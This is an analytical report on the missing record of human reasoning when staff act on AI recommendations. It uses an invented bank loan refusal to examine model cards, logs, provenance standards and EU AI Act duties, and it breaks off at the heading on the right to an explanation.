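# Why no standardized record yet captures the reasoning of a human who acted on an AI-generated recommendation

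## What is left behind when a person acts on an AI recommendation

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to score loan applications, rank job candidates or flag scans for a doctor, but leave the decision to a person. An *AI recommendation* is a score, ranking or proposed action that this person may accept, change or reject. Afterwards the organisation usually has a record of the recommendation and the outcome, but seldom of why the person followed the advice or departed from it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes the same gap in institutional decisions generally. Organisations keep the inputs and the result, but less often record which rule someone applied, to which material and with what limits.

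### A refused loan

An invented case shows how a person's reasoning can go unrecorded. A man applies to a bank for a loan of 20,000 euros. The bank's credit model, a program that uses data on past borrowers to estimate how likely a new one is to default, puts his risk at 14%. The bank's limit is 12%, so the system recommends refusal and lists three factors that raised the estimate: his existing debts relative to his income, a missed card payment last year, and only eight months in his present job. A loan officer opens the file at 10:02, looks at one payslip, and clicks to confirm the refusal at 10:06. The bank sends the applicant a letter, and nine months later he complains.

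The recommendation combined a prediction with a policy. The model's 14% estimate means that about fourteen in a hundred applicants like this one will default, and the bank chose the 12% limit. *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of the examiners' manual from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, describes setting a cut-off as one way for a bank to put its tolerance for risk into practice. Some banks also set a band of scores within which a person must review the application further, and a bank might want such a review for an application two points over the limit.

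When the complaint arrives, the bank still holds a good deal.

| What the bank holds | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 14%, the limit and the three factors | What the system recommended, and what drove the estimate | Whether the officer read the factors or agreed with them |
| The model version | Which model produced the score; with the applicant's data, the bank can compute it again | Whether she noticed anything that the data left out |
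| The times 10:02 and 10:06 | That she had four minutes with the file at most | What she did in them |
| The click under her user name | That someone logged in as her confirmed the refusal | Whether she was deciding or passing a result along |
| The refusal letter | What the bank told the applicant | Whether the grounds in the letter were hers |

Much of this comes from a *log*, an automatic, time-stamped list of events in a computer system. This bank's log records that she opened the file but not that she looked at a payslip. A more detailed log would have recorded that too, but not what she thought of the payslip, whether she doubted the model's figure, or whether she took the missed payment into account. It also wouldn't show whether she would have refused without seeing the 14%.

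The same is true of business software in general, where the trade publisher TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail from what it calls a decision trail. An audit trail records what happened, when, which user or system did it and whether anyone approved it. A decision trail would add the evidence available at the time, what the AI selected or summarised, what the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer accepted, questioned or edited. In TechTarget's hiring example, a recruiter may read only a summary of an interview that software conducted, and so makes the final choice from a view of the candidate that the software has already narrowed. The loan officer's view is narrowed in a similar but milder way, because her screen lists only three factors.

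Some of the missing material existed only during those four minutes. In June 2026, in a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum titled *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, the participant Royce Priem made this point about a doctor who departs from an AI system's advice. Later documentation cannot recover what the doctor saw, or whether she could still intervene, unless something captured it at the time. Similarly, the bank can rerun the old model but cannot reproduce the officer's reasoning.

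The bank can ask her why she decided as she did. By then she has probably handled hundreds of other files, and she knows that this applicant has complained. Her answer may be honest and even correct, but, as Brandes puts it, a reader cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation. That is the case for a *contemporaneous record*, which someone makes when taking the decision. The bank has no contemporaneous *decision record*, meaning a record of what was decided in one case, who decided it, what material that person relied on and for what reasons.

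Whether any reasoning is missing, though, depends on whether the officer had anything to decide. Brandes reserves decision records for matters that no agreed rule settles mechanically; where a rule does, an ordinary event log is enough. If the bank's policy is to refuse everyone above 12%, the click at 10:06 was a formality and none of her reasoning is missing. If she was free to lend at 14%, she made a decision and her reasons for it are lost. The click looks the same in both cases. The bank cannot sensibly treat the limit as final internally and then tell the applicant that a person decided his case.

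### The model's explanation and the officer's reasons

The three listed factors explain the model's output but do not give the officer's reasons, although a bank under pressure may well present them that way. An *explanation* is an account of how an output or a decision came about, and the factors account for the model's arriving at 14% rather than 9%. *Reasons* are the grounds on which the decision-maker relied and which she or the bank offers to justify the decision. "His existing debts raised the estimate" explains the score, whereas "I refused because a third of the pay on this payslip is overtime, which he may not keep" would be a reason. No one can tell from the bank's files whether the officer had such a thought.

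*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes how a model turns inputs into an output from how a person uses that output. Under the guidance, where a person is meaningfully involved, the organisation must also make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the output's help.

The definition of reasons given above includes both considerations that favour an action and considerations that move the person who acts, and philosophers distinguish the two because they can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls the former normative reasons and the latter motivating reasons, which the person takes to favour the action and which guide her in acting. The applicant's debts may be a good normative reason to refuse him but may have played no part in what the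 officer did. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related point that a justification shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. A complaints department could write a good justification of this refusal without speaking to the officer.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that customers need a justification for credit-scoring decisions. Technical accounts of a model, such as the weight of each input, mainly serve its developers and do not connect the facts of a customer's case with the contract and rules that apply to it. Górski compares the bank to a judge who calls an expert witness. An expert's opinion does not bind a Polish court, and although courts rarely depart from such opinions, a judge cannot write only that the expert has decided. In Górski's view, a bank should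 likewise not justify a decision by citing only the credit score.

As the comparison shows, the loan file has no passage in which the officer discusses the AI's recommendation and gives grounds for adopting it, as the judge does with the expert's view. Górski sensibly accepts that a record of reasons need not include everything that happened in the decision-maker's head, since nobody expects a judge to report wandering thoughts or the firing of neurons. But Górski also deliberately separates justifying a decision from how the decision-maker reached it, so a well-argued letter might meet that standard whatever happened between 10:02 and 10:06. Such a letter would not be enough for an applicant who wants to know whether anyone considered his case.

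### Accepting, changing and rejecting

The officer accepted the recommendation, but she could have changed it, for example by offering 12,000 euros or asking for a guarantor, or rejected it and lent the full 20,000. Changing and rejecting are both *overrides*, human decisions that depart from the AI recommendation. Lenders also classify overrides by direction. Under the definitions in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, granting this loan would be a low-side override because the bank would take on a risk the system would reject, while refusing an applicant the system would accept is a high-side override.

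Anyone comparing the recommendation with the outcome can see an override. The FDIC chapter observes that a lender who overrides a cut-off brings in information that the scoring system did not consider, so a reviewer can ask what that information was. Banks have a motive to ask, because the chapter warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off and tells examiners to expect managers to track how overrides perform. If the recommendation was changed, the difference between the two versions may be a further clue. An offer of 12,000 euros, for example, suggests that the amount was the trouble. None of this records the reasons for the override. An officer may lend above the limit because she spotted an error in the data or because the applicant is her cousin. Still, the files would at least prove that a person did something the system had not proposed.

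When a person accepts a recommendation, the record shows no mismatch between the recommendation and the decision. Suppose four officers receive this same file. The first works through the payslip, finds the income too thin and would have refused without the score. The second thinks the applicant will probably repay but defers to the model. The third believes her manager will not tolerate lending above the limit. The fourth clicks to confirm while on the phone. All four leave the same record, a refusal confirmed at 10:06.

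The time an officer took can count against her but proves little in her favour. A click two seconds after opening the file would rule out any reading of the payslip, but four minutes could be spent on a careful look or on a telephone call. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses almost the same example, a bank employee who decides on a loan from an AI system's credit assessment. It relays the old concern that people "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. They may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Relying too much on the output of an automated system is usually called *automation bias*, and the file does not distinguish a biased acceptance from a sound one.

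Researchers who study reliance on AI face the same obstacle. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that agreement with an AI system does not by itself show how its advice influenced the person. Experimenters therefore design studies to reveal that influence, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to do so. One is to record each person's decision before showing the advice, then look only at cases where the two disagreed. Anyone who switches has accepted the advice. The other is to compare people who received the advice with a control group who did not. Suppose that 40 of 100 officers would grant this loan without seeing the score, and only 25 of 100 would grant it after seeing the recommendation to refuse. The advice could have changed 40 decisions and changed a net 15, so the acceptance rate is 15/40, or about 38%.

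The bank has no initial decision from its officer and no control group. A control group would show only how officers tend to decide, and the applicant's complaint is about one officer. If the officer had been required to enter her provisional view before seeing the 14%, the bank could have compared that view with her click.

Organisations can also build the imbalance into their procedures. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends immigration actions to caseworkers. In August 2025 the campaigning charity Privacy International complained about it to the Information Commissioner's Office. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. In a statement published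 by Privacy International, Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor with clients in such cases, said officials sometimes accept recommendations "without any reasons given".

These are the complainants' accounts. The Home Office, in a passage the ICO quotes, says that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that "accept" means the action is appropriate, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting. The two descriptions are compatible, because an official who thought hard about a case and one who did not would both have pressed "accept". Where the file contains no reasons, neither side can show which kind of official handled the case.

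### What a usable record would need

A record that closed this gap would cover the time between the 14% appearing on the officer's screen and her click at 10:06. It would include what she had in front of her, what she checked, how she judged the recommendation, why she followed it and whether she was free not to. For the record to be useful beyond one bank, different organisations and software suppliers would have to record the same things in the same form, so that an auditor or an applicant's adviser could read it without first learning each system. For it to be reliable, the officer would have to make it at the time, and readers would need some grounds for believing that her stated reasons were the ones she acted on. A compulsory "reason" box is easy to standardise but does little for reliability, since an officer can type "agree with score" every time.

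A published standard may already provide such a record, perhaps within a single sector, and this needs checking. If none does, there are several possible explanations. Existing documents and logs may hold most of the information, but in separate places. The law may require a person to be involved without requiring that person to give reasons. Recording the reasons may seem like too much effort for a four-minute decision. Or people may be poor at reporting their own reasons, in which case a standard form would not be enough, because the officer filling it in might not know why she agreed with the score.

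## What existing AI documents and logs record, and what they omit

The bank in the loan case may hold much more material than its case file. Its credit model probably came with documentation, someone had to approve the system before officers used it, and the servers behind the officer's screen write technical records all day. If these materials contained her reasons, the bank would only have to collect them. Whether they could contain her reasons depends on what each record describes. Some describe a model or a dataset, others a whole system, a planned use or an organisation, and only a few describe a single event or case.

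### Documents written before the man applied

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model to its users. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) lists the usual contents as the model's intended use, the datasets and measures used to evaluate it, and its known limitations. A *datasheet* or *data card* describes a dataset, including its source, contents, known biases, and whether people consented to its use. Developers normally write these documents when they release the model or the data. The card for the bank's model might warn that its estimates are less reliable for people who have recently changed jobs, which would matter for an applicant with eight months in his post. If the officer gave the 14% estimate slightly less weight because of this warning, that would be part of her reasoning, but the card could not show that she had even read the warning.

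Many cards would not contain the warning. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in October 2022. They used keywords to detect which sections each card had. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% one on evaluation. These counts are old and come from a public platform where anyone can upload a model, so a bank's supplier may well be more thorough. Even a complete card would have nothing on this refusal, because it was finished before the man applied. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, likewise say that model cards are static and do not capture the decisions made in individual interactions.

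A *system card* covers the model and the software and safeguards around it. Mavračić describes it as a summary of risks, mitigations and performance. The technical documentation a supplier prepares for regulators and customers covers similar ground in more detail. For the loan system, it could explain how the software compares the score with the limit, why the screen lists three factors and at what point an officer must confirm. It would describe the confirm button but would not record how anyone used it.

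The bank itself would write an *impact assessment*, usually before it starts using the system, to set out whom the planned use could harm and how it intends to prevent that. The assessment may well mention the officer, typically by listing a loan officer's review as the safeguard in case the model misjudges unusual applicants. That records the bank's intention that someone should think about each case, but it doesn't show whether anyone did, which is the subject of the complaint.

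Companies increasingly keep such assessments on commercial governance platforms. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, analysed ten of these platforms and found that they had converged on similar components. Most combine an inventory of AI systems with risk assessments, and many add a questionnaire for each regulation. The inventory typically lists each system's name, purpose, owner, model details, data sources and deployment status. The platforms store each completed assessment with the system it concerns, so the bank would have an entry for its credit model but none for this applicant.

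Management-system files describe the organisation. According to Mavračić, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires procedures for planning operations and continually evaluating performance. A bank that follows it would keep policies, training records and minutes of reviews. These could be more useful to the applicant than documents about the model, because they may show whether a loan officer had authority to lend above 12%, and so whether there was a decision to explain. They would not show whether she considered using that authority.

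Mavračić proposes the policy card because existing cards describe a system without specifying what it may do. A policy card is a machine-readable file of rules, each of which allows an action, forbids it or requires escalation to a person. Its justification field is only for time-limited exceptions to a rule, so the bank could record why it relaxed the 12% limit for a month, but not why the officer refused one man.

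### Records made while the case was open

Logs come closer because software writes them as events happen and they concern this application, but how close depends on the format. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews several formats, including one for user interactions called UIlog. It has fields for the type of action, the part of the screen involved, the value entered, the time and the user. A log like this would show the officer opening the payslip, which the bank's less detailed log did not record.

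Solozobov also describes a format for clinical AI that records the model's version, output and confidence, and whether a radiologist signed off on the finding or ignored it. The log would show the same event whether the radiologist overlooked the finding or ignored it after seeing that the patient had moved during the scan and the suspicious shadow was only blur. Solozobov's claim that the format lets a hospital tell a model's failure from a clinician's lapse therefore seems too strong.

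Engineers tend to provide records of actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers, documents and other materials about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but a way for people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. The sample was not representative, and it concerned software that acts without a person approving each step, so the figures don't apply to loan officers. Shi and DiFranzo also distinguish between a log, which may be evidence when someone has to answer for an action, and the answer itself. That distinction does apply to loan officers.

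An approval workflow holds a single case until an authorised person releases it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes its own system, distinguishes software whose outputs a person can override from software that requires human judgement before it acts. The bank's system looks like the second, stricter kind because no letter goes out until an officer confirms, but confirming requires only a click. The workflow then stores the case number, the approver, the time and the new status.

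*Case notes* are the exception among these records, because a person writes them in free text and can include anything. A loan officer could enter "Declined, a third of the pay is overtime" in any notes field. Some professions expect such entries. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* cites the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, as requiring documentation of the clinical reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment. If a bank has its officers' reasons anywhere, they are probably in the notes. But what officers write depends on habit and instruction. The officer in the loan case wrote nothing, and when officers do write notes, one's "declined, see score" is hard to compare with another's half page.

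AI is also making notes harder to interpret. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital assistant that drafts a summary at the end of a visit, which the clinician can accept, edit or overwrite. Investigators would want to know how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with minimal edits. A lending system could similarly draft a sentence for the officer about debts and a missed payment. A reader who found the notes field filled in could then take the software's words for the officer's reasons.

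The table applies each kind of record to the loan.

| Record, and what it describes | Who writes it, and when | Usual fields | What it would hold about the loan | Missing fact about the officer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or datasheet: a model or dataset | Developers, at release | Training data, evaluation, uses, limitations | How the model was built and where it is weak | Whether she knew of a weakness and allowed for it |
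| System card or technical documentation: a system | Supplier, before delivery and at updates | Components, risks, safeguards, performance | How score, limit and screen work together | What she made of the three factors on the screen |
| Impact assessment: a planned use | The bank, before use | Purpose, people affected, risks, safeguards | That an officer's review should catch misjudged cases | Whether she looked for signs of a misjudgement |
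| Management-system files: an organisation | Managers, at intervals | Policies, roles, training, reviews | Who may lend above 12% | Whether she considered doing so |
| Telemetry or audit log: an event | Software, as it happens | Event, time, user, version | The 14%, the times 10:02 and 10:06, her user name | Whether she believed the 14% |
| Approval workflow: a single case | Software, at confirmation | Case, approver, status, time | A refusal confirmed under her name | Why she confirmed it |
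| Case notes: a single case | The officer, during or after review | Free text | Nothing, because she wrote none | The grounds she relied on |

### Four layers without a shared decision point

Even the technical records of one case may be hard to bring together. In April 2026, Solozobov named this the *Fragmented Trace Problem*. Four layers of an organisation's systems and rules each handle a decision separately, and nothing requires them to connect at a common point.

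In the loan case, the software that runs the model would log the model's version, its inputs and the 14%. A policy engine, which applies the bank's rules, would log that 14 exceeds 12 and the resulting recommendation to refuse. Monitoring software would log how quickly the servers responded and perhaps which database supplied the figure for the man's debts. The remaining layer, governance, consists of laws, standards and internal policies about what the bank must record. These layers don't have to use the same case number, so an investigator might have to match the 14% to the click at 10:06 by comparing times, which is risky if the bank decides hundreds of applications a day.

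Governance fits awkwardly into this scheme. Solozobov writes that all four layers generate traces, but the paper's examples of governance, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, generate none. Elsewhere in the paper, Solozobov says they prescribe what organisations should record without supplying a *data model*, an agreed list of fields and the form each must take. The other three layers produce logs, and governance sets requirements for them. The scheme has no layer for the officer, so her part in the case would be recorded under governance, mainly as a note of whether a person overrode the system.

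Solozobov then searched for a format that covers all four layers and found none among more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. The search covered the academic databases IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Scopus and OpenAlex, and combined phrases such as "decision log" and "audit trail schema" with qualifiers such as "AI" and "automated decision". A format counted only if it had a published, machine-readable definition of its fields. The results fell into five groups: formal standards, machine-learning formats, policy-engine logs, industry implementations and academic proposals.

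The nearest match was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. The log records the input to a rule, the result and the policy version. According to Solozobov, it contains no information about the model behind the input and no record of a human override. In the loan case, it could prove the undisputed point that the bank's software had applied the 12% limit correctly.

The scan warrants caution. Solozobov worked alone, with no second person checking which formats qualified, names only about half of the formats, and gives neither the search dates nor the number of results. Solozobov also proposes a new format and judges the existing ones against requirements from Solozobov's own framework. Because the new format was built to satisfy those requirements, it was likely to be the only one that did.

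The scan's search criteria matter more here than who ran it. Its search terms concern logs and schemas, not reasons, rationales or case notes. It required a machine-readable definition, which would exclude a well-designed paper form or a template that tells officers what to write. A format also had to cover all four layers to pass, so one with an excellent field for the officer's reasons but no field for the model version would have failed. The finding is fairly good evidence that no common log joins the machine records of a decision, but it doesn't settle whether some sector already has a standard way to record why a person agreed with a machine's recommendation.

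### Who did what, and with what

The PROV data model is an established standard that connects people, materials and outcomes in a single record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted it in April 2013 to describe *provenance*, the history of how something came to exist. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds the model from a few concepts. An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

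The loan refusal fits this model easily. The application, the payslip, the score and the refusal are entities, the review between 10:02 and 10:06 is an activity, and the officer is an agent acting on behalf of the bank. Named relations join these into a graph, in which the review *used* the score, *generated* the refusal and *was associated with* the officer. The graph can also include a *plan*, the steps the agent intended to follow, such as the bank's lending policy.

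In PROV, an activity can use something that has no influence on the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. *Derivation* is a stronger relation that requires one entity to have influenced another, and PROV does not specify how to establish that influence. A graph could correctly record that the officer's review used the payslip even if she barely glanced at it, but someone would have to know what she did with the payslip to record that the refusal derived from it.

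Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) worked with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office to test PROV on a fictional loan company in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*. The company's model estimates the chance that a borrower will not repay. Software approves applicants below 20% and rejects those above 50%, and a loan officer decides the cases in between. In their example, the estimate is 35% and the recommendation is to approve, but the officer rejects the loan. A reader would most expect a reason for this kind of decision, where a person overrides the recommendation.

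The graph does not record why the officer departed from the recommendation. It links the officer's review to the application, the credit history, an outside agency's credit score, the recommendation and the company's review policy, and then to a decision marked "rejected". The team drew up thirteen categories of question people might ask about a loan, including which data the company used, who did what and when, and whether the applicant's gender counted against him. None covers the officer's reasons for departing from the recommendation. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge the wider difficulty, leaving open how to tell whether human involvement was meaningful and what extra labels in the graph would help.

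Their demonstration also shows how a graph can imply that inputs influenced a decision when no one knows that they did. It turns the links into sentences for the applicant, such as one stating that the officer's decision "was based on" four listed inputs, even though the officer is simulated. In Open Provenance's *Provenance for Loan Decision #372*, a graph from July 2025, the model puts the risk at 44% and recommends approval, and a "credit officer" again rejects the loan. The graph gives start and end times for the model's calculation but none for the officer's review. Processing the whole application took about 1.5 milliseconds. This is harmless in a demonstration, but the graph labels the result a human decision and derives it from all four inputs, just as it would if an officer had spent an hour on the file.

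In *Modelling causes for actions with the Decision and PROV ontologies*, Car (2017) explains that the PROV ontology (a formal vocabulary of classes and relations) can express who did what and when, but has no specific classes for motivations. Its relations describe what activities used or produced, which does not ordinarily include a motive. Car notes that a reader may infer a motive if the graph includes the instructions that someone followed. In the loan case, those instructions are the lending policy, which is the same for every applicant.

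For a similar reason, PROV cannot represent the options a person rejected. Its relations connect things that had some effect, and a rejected option produced nothing. If the officer considered a smaller loan or a guarantor and rejected both, the graph would look the same as if she had considered neither.

A PROV record can still include reasons. Moreau and Missier allow an entity to be an idea, and designed the model so that particular fields could add their own terms. A bank could create an entity called "reason" and link it to the refusal. But if another bank called it "rationale" and attached it to the officer, an auditor working with both banks would have to learn two conventions.

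A shared vocabulary for this nearly existed. Before PROV, *Use Case Provenance of Decision Making Emergency Response*, which Naja and Moreau submitted to a W3C group on provenance, listed the justification of decisions as its main concern. In 2012 another W3C group published a Decision Ontology as possible material for a standard, but Car reports that the process was never completed. Car later adapted the ontology to PROV as the *Decision Provenance ontology (DecPROV)*, which adds classes for a question, the selection of options, the requirements that an option must meet, and the answer. In Car's example, a requirement about allergies rules out penicillin for a patient with a throat infection. A DecPROV graph of the loan refusal would need at least two options, so it could not present refusal as the only course considered. However, DecPROV is one researcher's extension and not a W3C standard.

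### Traces of software and models of rules

PROV describes how a result came about. Engineers who want to know why a page loads slowly use *telemetry*, the measurements that software emits as it runs, and OpenTelemetry is a common open standard for it. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines a trace as the path of a request through an application. Each step is a *span*, which contains a name, a reference to the step that triggered it, start and end times, and any attributes and events that engineers attach.

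When the officer opens the file at 10:02, her browser sends a request. One span might cover fetching the application, another calling the model and a third comparing the 14% with the limit. Her click at 10:06 sends another request, with spans for saving the refusal and queuing the letter. These spans give the bank a precise record of what the software did at the start and end of the review. But unless the bank's engineers connect the two requests, they produce separate traces, and neither covers the four minutes she had the file open.

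OpenTelemetry has been adding vocabulary for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still had the status "Development" in a copy from April 2026, defines a span for a call to a generative model. OpenTelemetry also has a field for an evaluator's free-form explanation of a score given to a model's output, for example for factual accuracy. A bank could use this field to record an officer's grounds for refusing a loan, but that would be a misuse, because those grounds are not an assessment of the model's output. Solozobov judges that OpenTelemetry as a whole shows what happened in a system but captures neither the rationale for a decision nor the alternatives.

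Decision models set out how an organisation ought to decide. The best-known notation for them is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), from the Object Management Group, an industry standards body. Car calls it mature and very widely used in business process modelling. A DMN model shows which inputs a decision needs and can put the rules in a table. The bank's table might have one row that approves applicants up to 12%, another that refers those between 12% and 15% to an officer, and a third that refuses the rest. Software that applies the table can log which row matched.

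If the bank refuses everyone above 12%, the matching row in the table is the whole reason for the refusal. If the table refers a case to a person, the logged row explains only why she received it. The bank could try to write rules for her step as well, covering overtime, guarantors and new jobs. Those rules would leave her less to decide, but her reasons would still be needed for whatever they didn't cover.

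### What the combined file would still lack

If every system at the bank used one identifier for the application, an investigator could reconstruct the whole sequence of events. She could see which version of the model produced the 14%, what weaknesses had been documented in that version, and that the three factors were on the screen at 10:02. A detailed interaction log might also show that the officer opened the payslip at 10:03 and kept it open for two minutes. The bank's policies would show that the officer could lend up to 15% on her own authority.

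The applicant would be much better off with this file than with the one the bank has. It would rule out some explanations for the refusal, such as that nobody opened his payslip or that the officer had no choice. It would be less useful for telling apart the four officers imagined earlier. The one on the phone might be identifiable because she opened nothing, but the other three could each, for different reasons, have kept the payslip open for two minutes and then clicked, in which case their combined files would be identical.

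More data of the same kind would not separate them reliably. If the officer had confirmed her last 400 recommendations without opening a payslip, the bank would have reason to doubt her reviews in general, but it still would not know why she confirmed this one, where she did open the payslip. A long run of agreement would not prove carelessness either if the model was usually right.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* argues that an audit trail assembled from logs afterwards cannot replace a record of the reasoning made as it occurred. It presents this as a common requirement of several regimes, including the EU AI Act. That is a stretch, because the Act's duty to log events does not require anyone to record reasoning. But the practical point holds, because a trail assembled from logs can contain only what people and systems have already recorded. The model's developers wrote about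 the model, the bank's managers wrote about its policies, and the software logged each request and click. Only the officer could have supplied her grounds for the refusal, and she did not have to write them down to confirm it at 10:06.

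## What laws and draft standards require to be recorded

The bank's software let the officer confirm the refusal without giving a reason. A law could have required the bank to ask for one, and in Europe the first law to check is the EU's AI Act. The Act's most detailed duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems, which include those for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, migration control and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the bank bought its credit model, the seller is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

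The Act's rules on logs, oversight and explanations don't require the officer to record why she accepted the model's recommendation. But the rule on explanations may require the bank to give the applicant information that only the officer can provide.

### When the EU rules apply

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared nine days earlier and postponed them. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, delays in technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

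The amended Article 113 postpones the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, such as the credit model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that comes under EU product legislation, such as software in medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The postponement does not cover Article 86, the right to an explanation.

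Even in December 2027, the rules may not apply to this bank. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could keep using it outside these rules without significantly changing its design. Banks replace their models, so the exemption would probably not last, but it could cover several years of refused loans.

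### Logs of what the system did

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs should help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, help the provider to monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer to monitor its operation.

All three purposes concern how the system behaves. If the credit model began to give everyone with a new job a 30% risk, a log that served these purposes should show it. If an officer confirmed every refusal without reading the file, that would not be a fault in the system, although a bank that monitored its system thoroughly might want to know about it.

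The Act specifies minimum log contents only for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must give the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even this requirement, the most specific in Article 12, does not include recording why those people accepted the match.

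Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that Article 12 sets no minimum content for credit-scoring logs. The provider decides how detailed the logs need to be for the three purposes. The bank's existing log, with its score, times and user name, might well be enough. Article 12 allows a provider to add a box for the officer's reasons and save what she types, but does not require it.

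Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the period must suit the system's intended purpose and that other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different one.

The applicant in the loan case complained after nine months. An employer or landlord who used a high-risk system could have deleted the logs by then, if six months was a defensible retention period for that use. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance, however, must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the retention period depends on that law. Mahale notes that lawmakers were not thinking about tracing an AI system's decisions when they decided how detailed this documentation should be.

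Mahale also compares these periods with the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. For many systems, the description of the confirm button could therefore be kept more than nine years longer than the record that someone pressed it. Regulators will be able to demand access to a provider's logs, but the logs will contain only what the provider chose to record.

These two articles require logs to be kept but don't require anything to be added to them. Article 26 does include one duty to document individual cases, which applies when police use remote biometric identification on recordings after the event. They must document each use in the relevant police file, but the article does not mention the officer's grounds for trusting a match. It does prohibit police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the match, and a breach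 would be hard to detect if the file contained no reasons.

### Oversight as an ability

Article 14 deals with the people who use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a way that enables them to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
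- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

In the loan case, the officer should know that the model is weaker on people who have recently changed jobs, understand what 14% means and be able to lend anyway. The provider complies by making it possible for her to disagree, for example with an override button, even if she never considers using it. Article 14 lists only abilities, and it does not require a record of her using them in a particular case.

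Article 26 also requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank's policy makes the 12% limit final, she seems to lack the authority to override a recommendation to refuse. To rely on her as its overseer, the bank would have to let her lend at 14% at least sometimes, and then her reasons for not doing so would matter. The two articles make the missing reasons more important but don't require anyone to record them.

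For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. A second reviewer makes unthinking confirmation less likely, but the log need only name the two reviewers, who may both have accepted the match for the same bad reason.

Spain's AI supervision agency has published a practical guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). It is not binding and predates the postponement, but it is unusually specific about documentation. It recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. In one example, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family and a public official validates or changes it. If the system proposed 400 euros and the official granted 300, the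 record would hold both figures and show that she had intervened. If she granted 400, the record would be as uninformative as the click at 10:06.

The guide also lists 32 documents that could help demonstrate compliance. The deployer is wholly or partly responsible for twelve of them. Eight set out what the organisation needs from the system, on matters such as accuracy, security and records. The other four describe the governance model, its special rules for biometric identification, the level of autonomy the organisation has given the system, and the procedure that goes with that level. All twelve concern the organisation or the system in general, and none records one person's decision in a particular case.

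The guide does mention reasons, but as something the system should supply. In the aid example, the system must be able to explain to families in plain language why they received a certain amount or why their application failed. That works as long as the official follows the proposal for the reasons the system gives. If she reduces the amount because she has learned that a relative is paying the family's rent, the system can explain only why it proposed 400 euros.

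AESIA suggests a way to test whether people think about what they approve. In a "forced error" test, the system is made to produce wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether staff notice and correct them. The bank could show its officers a test file in which a well-paid applicant with no debts scores 40%. An officer who confirmed the refusal would show that she relies too much on the score. But this would be evidence about her habits, and would not settle how she handled the real file.

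### The right to an explanation

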